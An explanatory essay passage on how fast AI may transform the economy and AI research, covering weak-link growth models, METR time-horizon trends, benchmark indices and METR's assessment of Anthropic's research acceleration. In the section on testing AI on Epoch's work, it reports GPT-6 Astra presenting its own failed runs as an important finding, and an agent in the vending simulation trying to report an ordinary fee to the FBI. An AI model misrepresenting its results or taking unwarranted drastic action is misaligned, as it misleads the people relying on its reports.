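That is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. To get the 4.6%, Acemoglu started with 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of which tasks language models could speed up. Those tasks made up about 20% of the economy. He then assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of them within ten years, a figure from research on computer vision.

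The 14.4% came from two experiments with early language models. In one, people using ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40% less time. In the other, customer service workers with an assistant based on GPT-3 resolved 14% more problems an hour. Acemoglu averaged these to get a 27% saving in labour costs. Labour is a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is 14.4%. He suspected this was too high because the experiments used tasks that were easy for AI to learn. Adjusting for harder tasks lowered his final estimate to 0.53%.

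The result is very sensitive to these inputs. If firms could profitably use AI for all of the exposed 20%, the gain would be about 2.9%. If the average saving also doubled, the gain would be about 5.7%. According to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points to productivity growth each year, roughly ten times his figure.

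The method also leaves out new goods, since a drug that doesn't exist yet has no cost for AI to reduce. It leaves out faster science, where each discovery can help produce the next, and assumes the models don't improve during the ten years. It therefore reasonably estimates what the AI of 2023 could do for the economy of 2023. The restated versions of the pivotal-century thesis are about much better AI that makes discoveries, so a low estimate from this method is only weak evidence against them.

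### How weak links hold back growth

A more general argument for slow change applies even if AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks. Suppose an engineer needs ten weeks to supply a custom machine, five to design it and five to build and test it. If AI makes the design instantaneous, the next machine still takes five weeks. The engineer is only twice as fast, and further improvements in AI's designs won't save any more time.

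Economists call building and testing the "weak link" here. Charles Jones of Stanford illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of working parts but was destroyed in 1986 by the failure of one rubber seal (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Jones also points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its users aren't 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate.

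Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also of Stanford, describe how much tasks depend on each other with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is above 1, plenty of one task can make up for a lack of another. If it is below 1, every task is essential, as a car needs both an engine and brakes. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of output. For σ below 1, output is then multiplied by

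(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table gives the result for three values of σ.

| | Software (s = 2%) | All work done at a computer (s = one-third) | Half of all tasks (s = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| σ = 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. With that value, even infinite productivity in everything people do at a computer would raise output by less than a fifth. However, the formula keeps the amount of other work fixed. The engineer did better than the figure in the first row because the time saved on design went into building more machines. If AI frees many workers to do the remaining tasks, the gains will be larger too.

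The restated thesis mainly concerns growth over time, as AI becomes able to take over more tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti simulate this process, with better AI producing ideas that lead to more automation. In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, and growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes in that simulation become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

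If 5% of tasks always needed people and σ were 0.3, infinite productivity at the other tasks would raise output less than fourfold. Growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people improved at the remaining 5%. So the model allows an economic explosion only once AI can do practically everything.

The forecasts depend on the speed of automation, and there is little evidence about it. Jones and Tonetti based that speed on history, and they measured past automation partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a measurement they call "heroic". The larger problem is that even their fast simulation assumes the pace of the computer industry, where people rather than AI did the research.

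### Replies to the case for slow change

Many people who expect faster growth accept that weak links limit it but think AI will soon remove them. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. In a 2026 model described in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues found that growth could explode despite bottlenecks if automation spread quickly enough from task to task.

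The pseudonymous writer theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AIs. If a task is missing from the training data, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it. This directly challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that better models won't be enough to automate deciding and delivering. But some tasks may stay human because people want someone accountable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking AI's work could be the last bottleneck, where the final 1% of human oversight limits everything else.

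Another reply is that AI can help with its own adoption. An AI agent can read a company's documents, write the code that connects old systems to new ones and teach the staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. An agent can also use software made for people, so a company may not have to rebuild its systems first. This could greatly shorten the stages of adoption that depend on learning and technical work.

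It would help less where someone has to give permission or give something up. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. They also see AI companies' behaviour as evidence against the hope that AGI will remove such barriers. In 2025 OpenAI was sending its own engineers to help customers, including the tractor maker John Deere, fit AI into their work. This suggests that current models need help with adoption, though it may not predict what much better models will need.

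The most important reply for the restated thesis is that AI would come into use much faster inside AI research than in the rest of the economy, as Davidson argued in his 2023 report. A frontier lab builds its own tools and employs the people who use them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's slowest stage, which takes decades across an economy, might take a lab months. Computing power could still limit the research, but public habits and old laws would hardly affect it.

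### Agreement on early AGI, disagreement about what follows

Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological anchors forecast that Karnofsky relied on, thinks the gap between AI's progress in the lab and its effects in the world now explains much of the disagreement about AI. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) observes that even people who worry relatively little about AI destroying humanity often expect AGI within five or ten years, and that a few think it has already arrived. She suspects that many of them expect AGI to take far longer to transform the physical world.

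Narayanan fits this description. In his lecture he agreed that AGI is already here, in the sense that today's models are capable enough to transform the economy, given a couple of decades of work on everything around them. He rejects a race between countries to build AGI first because he thinks no single level of capability would bring the economic rewards.

People also mean different things by AGI, and Cotra notes that those who expect it soonest often have a milder version in mind. Cotra therefore measures takeoff by progress in physical technologies such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. If in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past two decades, happened in each calendar year.

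In a fast takeoff, AI improves its own software for months until it is vastly superhuman, while physical technology changes little. Within months, weeks or even days, it then produces inventions that would have taken people centuries. In a slow takeoff, AI and robots first have to automate the physical work behind AI too, including making chips. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years, but people see physical signs of the change before AI can do all of science. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think AI would only speed up research modestly or stop it from slowing down.

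Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, or about ten years of progress per calendar year. The slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations is close to no takeoff, though it measures economic growth rather than technological progress. Cotra's description of the sceptics is an impression and is not based on a survey, but it fits what Narayanan and Jones have written.

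Much of the argument about national power and safety depends on the speed of takeoff. A six-month lead in AI could put a country centuries ahead in weapons if takeoff is fast, but could matter very little if there is no takeoff. The speed also affects how much time a slowdown would gain. Cotra would like a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before facing that of 2200.

Cotra's measure covers physical technology, so it could miss damage that AI does through software. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers sooner. To cure a disease, researchers need every step to work, from the idea to the clinical trial. A criminal with an AI that is superhuman at hacking needs to break only one link, perhaps in the financial system or a virology laboratory, and doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt the technology.

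## Whether task-length and benchmark trends show decisive AI approaching

How soon a takeoff could begin depends partly on how soon AI can do long, difficult work without help. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In March 2025 it began measuring models by their time horizon, the length of task, in human expert working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's chart of time horizons rises so steeply that many people read it as a forecast of when AI will be able to do a researcher's job.

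### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether each attempt succeeded. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from distorting the result. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates, often from experts. Each model makes six attempts at every task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.

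Models usually do well on tasks that take a person a few minutes and badly on tasks that take days. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the chance of success against the logarithm of the task's length. With the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to 16. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives horizons for stricter standards. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time at four-hour tasks and 99% of the time at ten-minute tasks.

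The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, some of which a model completes much more reliably than others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

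### From 50 minutes to a working week

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave the first results, showing that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had reached about 50 minutes. METR projected that in under five years agents could do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

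Growth in the time horizon then sped up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reported that by early 2026 the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, and they couldn't keep doing so once it took up a large share of their computing budgets.

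| Model | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | about 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026, on new tasks | about a working week |

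The last figure comes from a report by The Information, summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The report also gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months after March 2025, it would have reached only about six hours by November 2026.

The newer estimates are much less precise than the older ones. METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Opus 4.6 one of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the test had only 19 software tasks that took people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Once a model can do most of the hardest tasks, METR has little evidence of where its success rate falls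 to 50%. David Rein of METR warned people to take the noise seriously, and Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration that winter might be a statistical artefact. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A full-time working month is about 167 hours. Growing from 16 hours to 167 is a factor of 10.4, or about 3.4 doublings. That would take about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 24 if it doubles every seven. Counting from May 2026, models would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027 or spring 2028.

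The date depends more on the doubling time than on the exact starting point. If the true horizon in May was only eight hours, the date is just one doubling time later. But a very wide interval still matters. The ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 are more than three and a half doublings apart, which is over 14 months even at the faster pace.

### Why a month on this scale may not be a month of work

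METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Most jobs also involve vague requests, other people and results that no program can score. In its first study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Code can also pass every test and still be too badly organised for a team to maintain, and METR later found that agents' scores dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

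The people METR times are also new to the code. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, who may need hours for work a regular team member could do much faster. If the regular team member would be three times as fast, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to a little over five hours of that person's work. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would take about six more months to reach 16 hours of that person's work.

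Reliability matters too, since few employers would be satisfied with work that fails half the time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend from a lower starting point.

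Another objection is that companies train their models on material similar to the test tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then mattered most, so a model could gain a lot by solving one or two more. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning exercises, which AI companies were already trying hard to improve at for commercial reasons. This could exaggerate progress on other kinds of work even if no company cheated. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The results mostly stayed within the earlier intervals, so the trend didn't depend on the original set of tasks, although the new tasks were of much the same kind.

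Cotra gives a reason the number could understate what is coming. A one-hour bug is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on the one before, but a team can usually split a month-long project into parts. If few month-long projects are truly indivisible, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to keep a project of any size moving, with some managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project well enough might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more plans and records than people would. For software, the important threshold could therefore be shorter than a month, though nobody knows what it is.

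### What METR measures now

METR's original tasks had become too easy by the summer of 2026. In June METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in a separate, more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

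Three months later, METR's September 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR added a few tests of its own. In one called Sunlight, an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Another is a restricted version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Such evidence may show research ability better than a single number does, but outsiders have to take more of it on trust.

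METR published a new version of the chart on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence on the abilities that matter for AI research. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on the checkable tasks was still exponential, but the models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

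These results matter to the case for an intelligence explosion because deciding what to test is a large part of research. But the tests are harsh, since METR's staff design evaluations professionally and might reject most ideas from a capable newcomer too. Scores of zero also give no trend, so they can't show whether models are far from producing a useful design or only a few months away.

Meanwhile, models kept improving at tasks with verifiable results. METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks in a summary of its tests published on November 9. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely.

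### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks eventually become too easy, so the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many of them on a single scale. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. When a model's capability matches a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. Epoch can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.

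Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. This beat the trend since September 2024, in which the top score had risen by about 14 points a year. By November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

An overall score can hide large differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported an earlier overall score of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167. Astra's overall score has since changed from 166 to 169, so little should be read into a gap of two or three points.

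The points have no natural unit, so a steady rise on the index doesn't show whether AI's usefulness is growing steadily or exponentially. Forecasters sometimes convert the points into time horizons. If the index rises 14 points in a year and the time horizon grows tenfold, each point corresponds to a horizon about 18% longer. But that conversion assumes the two measures will keep moving together beyond the range where METR could check. Anthropic's own version of the index appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as a measure of how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

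### Tests on whole projects and jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. People judge whether a client would find the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In 46% of the failures the quality was too low, and in 36% the agent delivered incomplete or malformed work. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

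This is the strongest evidence that AI is getting better at messy work as well as tidy tests. The improvement is also less sudden than it looks, because a client rejects a project if any important part is bad. Suppose a project has ten independent parts and each must be acceptable. Raising the success rate on each part from 69% to about 92% would raise the success rate for whole projects from 2.5% to 41%. Steady improvement can leave a score close to zero for years and then make it climb quickly, so a low score today is weak evidence that automation is far off.

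Epoch found something similar when it tested AI on its own staff's work, from graphic design to planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but every one of their outputs would still have needed to be revised or discarded. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style. Models had already passed the bar for one task, making basic charts, so Epoch dropped it from the test and began to automate it.

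Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, and still none met Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch is a demanding employer, and a research organisation's work isn't typical of the economy, but it does resemble the research that AI would have to take over in an intelligence explosion.

Running a business tests whether an agent can stay sensible for months. In 2025 the start-up Andon Labs introduced Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine, orders stock and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one person who tried it, but even the best models failed in some runs. In one, the agent mistook an ordinary daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Andon Labs and Anthropic then had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's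 office, where it lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Andon Labs has since put AI in charge of other shops and a café. One shop can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but its profits also depend on its location and customers, so these trials are better for finding weaknesses than for showing a trend.

### What the work costs

An agent that can do a task will change little if it costs more than a person. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $40 per million tokens of output (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Agents reread much of their earlier work at each step, so one might read 100 million tokens and write five million during a task that would take an engineer a 40-hour week. At those prices, the agent would cost $1,000, compared with $4,000 for an engineer at $100 an hour.

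The engineer still has to check the agent's work and redo it if it fails. At a 50% success rate, the agent saves $2,000 of the engineer's time on average. After paying the $1,000 bill, the company comes out ahead only if checking takes less than ten hours. At 25% or lower, the company can't come out ahead. Better reliability can therefore matter more than a lower price, and a task whose results are hard to check may not be worth giving to the agent even if it usually succeeds.

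Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. They built their benchmark, GDPx, from 206 tasks in fields where they think a better model is worth the most, such as chip design, biology and AI research. Companies will spend heavily when the work is valuable enough, as they do on AI research. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers ran up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents, which would pay nearly 29 engineers at $100 an hour for an eight-hour day.

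### Whether messy work is catching up

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) measured how well the company's agents do its own research work. By Udinmwen's account, the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a trained model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of two to four hours on METR's tasks in August 2025. On this rough comparison, AI performance on real research work was about 15 months behind performance on METR's tidy tasks.

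The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is much larger and still growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from scores on Epoch's index. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for comparable models. By his figures, the real horizons were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. OpenAI's horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

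Naam is right that people shouldn't treat a forecast from benchmarks as a measurement of real work, but the 80% standard exaggerates the difference. Some real tasks are impossible for an agent at any length, perhaps because it lacks access to a system or because the request makes no sense. If 15% of tasks are like this for the earlier model with a 16-hour horizon and a k of 1, its 50% horizon falls from 16 hours to about 11, while its 80% horizon falls from four hours to one. If 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. Four months is also a short time to establish a trend, and Anthropic hasn't released comparable data.

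AI is improving quickly at messy work, but it is unclear whether the gap with tidy work is closing. The Remote Labor Index suggests that it is, and OpenAI's data suggest that it isn't. The pivotal-century thesis could be right even if the gap remains. If agents can now do about two and a half hours of real research with a 50% success rate, that length must double six times to reach a month of work. This would take until about September 2028 at the recent pace and until spring 2030 at the older one. Both dates fall within the decade that proponents call decisive.

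The extrapolation depends on the trend continuing and on research being made up of tasks like the ones OpenAI counted. The trend has held up well since 2019, though most of that record comes from work with checkable answers. It is much less certain that research is made up of such tasks, because nobody can check a choice of research programme the way mathematicians have checked AI's recent proofs, and the results of a bad choice may take months to appear. Trends in task length are therefore good evidence that AI will soon do most of the checkable work in a laboratory, but much weaker evidence that it will know what the laboratory should do next.

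## Whether AI is speeding up AI research, and whether the gain compounds

Even if AI can't choose a laboratory's next project, it may help researchers finish the current one much sooner. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work, and people judge their own uplift badly. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. The developers expected AI to cut their time by about a quarter. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), but afterwards the developers still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

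The slowdown is weak evidence about the AI of late 2026, because the developers were using much less capable models. But the gap between the developers' beliefs about their speed and the measured results still casts doubt on every survey in which engineers estimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but by February 2026 the design was no longer working well. The raw results showed some evidence of a speed-up. But METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, so the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were probably missing. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but considered the data very weak evidence of how much.

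In a newer study design, no one has to work without AI. In the pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model, and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is better evidence than a survey, but it measures only how much more a newer model helps than an older one. The task also has a clear score, so it is the kind of work that AI does best.

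### What Anthropic measures inside the company

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, gives internal figures up to May 2026:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits before February 2025 | over 80% in May 2026 | Lines differ in importance |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much in spring 2026 | Counts quantity, not quality |
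| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 | Another copy of Claude is the judge |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | about 3 times in May 2025 | about 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how slow the code was to begin with |
| Claude's next step judged better than the researcher's | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April 2026 | Covers only moments when the researcher went off course |

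The last row bears most directly on research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared that suggestion with the researcher's choice. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that Claude's judgement is improving. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test used only moments when they had gone wrong. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

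Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, and cited METR's work on how developers overestimate how much AI helps them. METR had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. In that survey, Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

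### Why eight times more code is not eight times more research

If coding used to take half of a researcher's week and every project still needed the same mix of work, even instant coding would only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase means researchers are using code in place of other work, or writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

A standard formula from economics allows for some substitution:

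research output = (code)^½ × (everything else)^½

If the amount of code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises to the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times its earlier level. If Claude also needs twice as many lines as a person for the same job, the effective increase in code is fourfold and output doubles. If half of what remains has almost no value, output rises to about 1.4 times its earlier level. These figures leave out any help AI gives with reading and planning, which would raise them.

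Some of the extra work would not have been done without AI. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so Anthropic gained something useful but didn't save four years of planned work. Meanwhile, human code review became a bottleneck, and staff had far more ideas than the company could pursue.

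Faster researchers also have to wait for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, models the pace of software progress as (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. With unchanged compute, a 2.8-fold increase in labour makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true fourfold uplift would mean that Anthropic found its AI as valuable as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. In Greenblatt's formula, that would more than double the pace of software progress, so a casual answer to a staff poll can imply a great deal about how close an intelligence explosion is.

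### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress itself comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the company's data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try them (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

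Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

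The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to make assumptions, for instance about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions give figures from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR said the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

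METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR thought that other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the largest factor. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

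AI was still mainly helping people. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff's average estimate in October was that the best internal model made people 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Outsiders can't check the central conclusion, so they have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reported that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who saw all of it. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers speed up their research, which is plausible. METR disclosed that one member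 of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

The result surprised close followers of the subject. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement). Given METR's access and its freedom to reach its own conclusions, the acceleration is probably real. The evidence for its size is much weaker, and the evidence for how much of it AI caused is weaker still.

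### Anthropic's threshold and its August report

METR's estimate falls very close to a threshold that Anthropic had set in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for dramatic acceleration due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to growth in compute or other inputs.

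Cotra took no part in METR's assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence, but judged from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The public numbers are less conclusive, since 1.9 is just below 2 and the interval extends well to either side. The comparison periods may also differ. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic had a slow stretch in those 19 months, the increase over its fastest earlier rate would be smaller.

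In a securities filing at the start of November, Anthropic said it might soon meet the threshold, and in an amended filing on November 10 it said it had. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy counts expected acceleration, so Anthropic can meet the threshold without claiming that AI has already doubled its pace.

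The company had been more reassuring in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the same risk report was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

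METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had kept its own rating for this risk at "low", but with less conviction than before because models had become too good for its best task-based tests.

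Readers of the public report did not learn how close the August estimate was until November. That is a long delay if AI progress has doubled in speed, because the months from mid-July to early November would then contain more than seven months of progress at the old pace.

### The feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips

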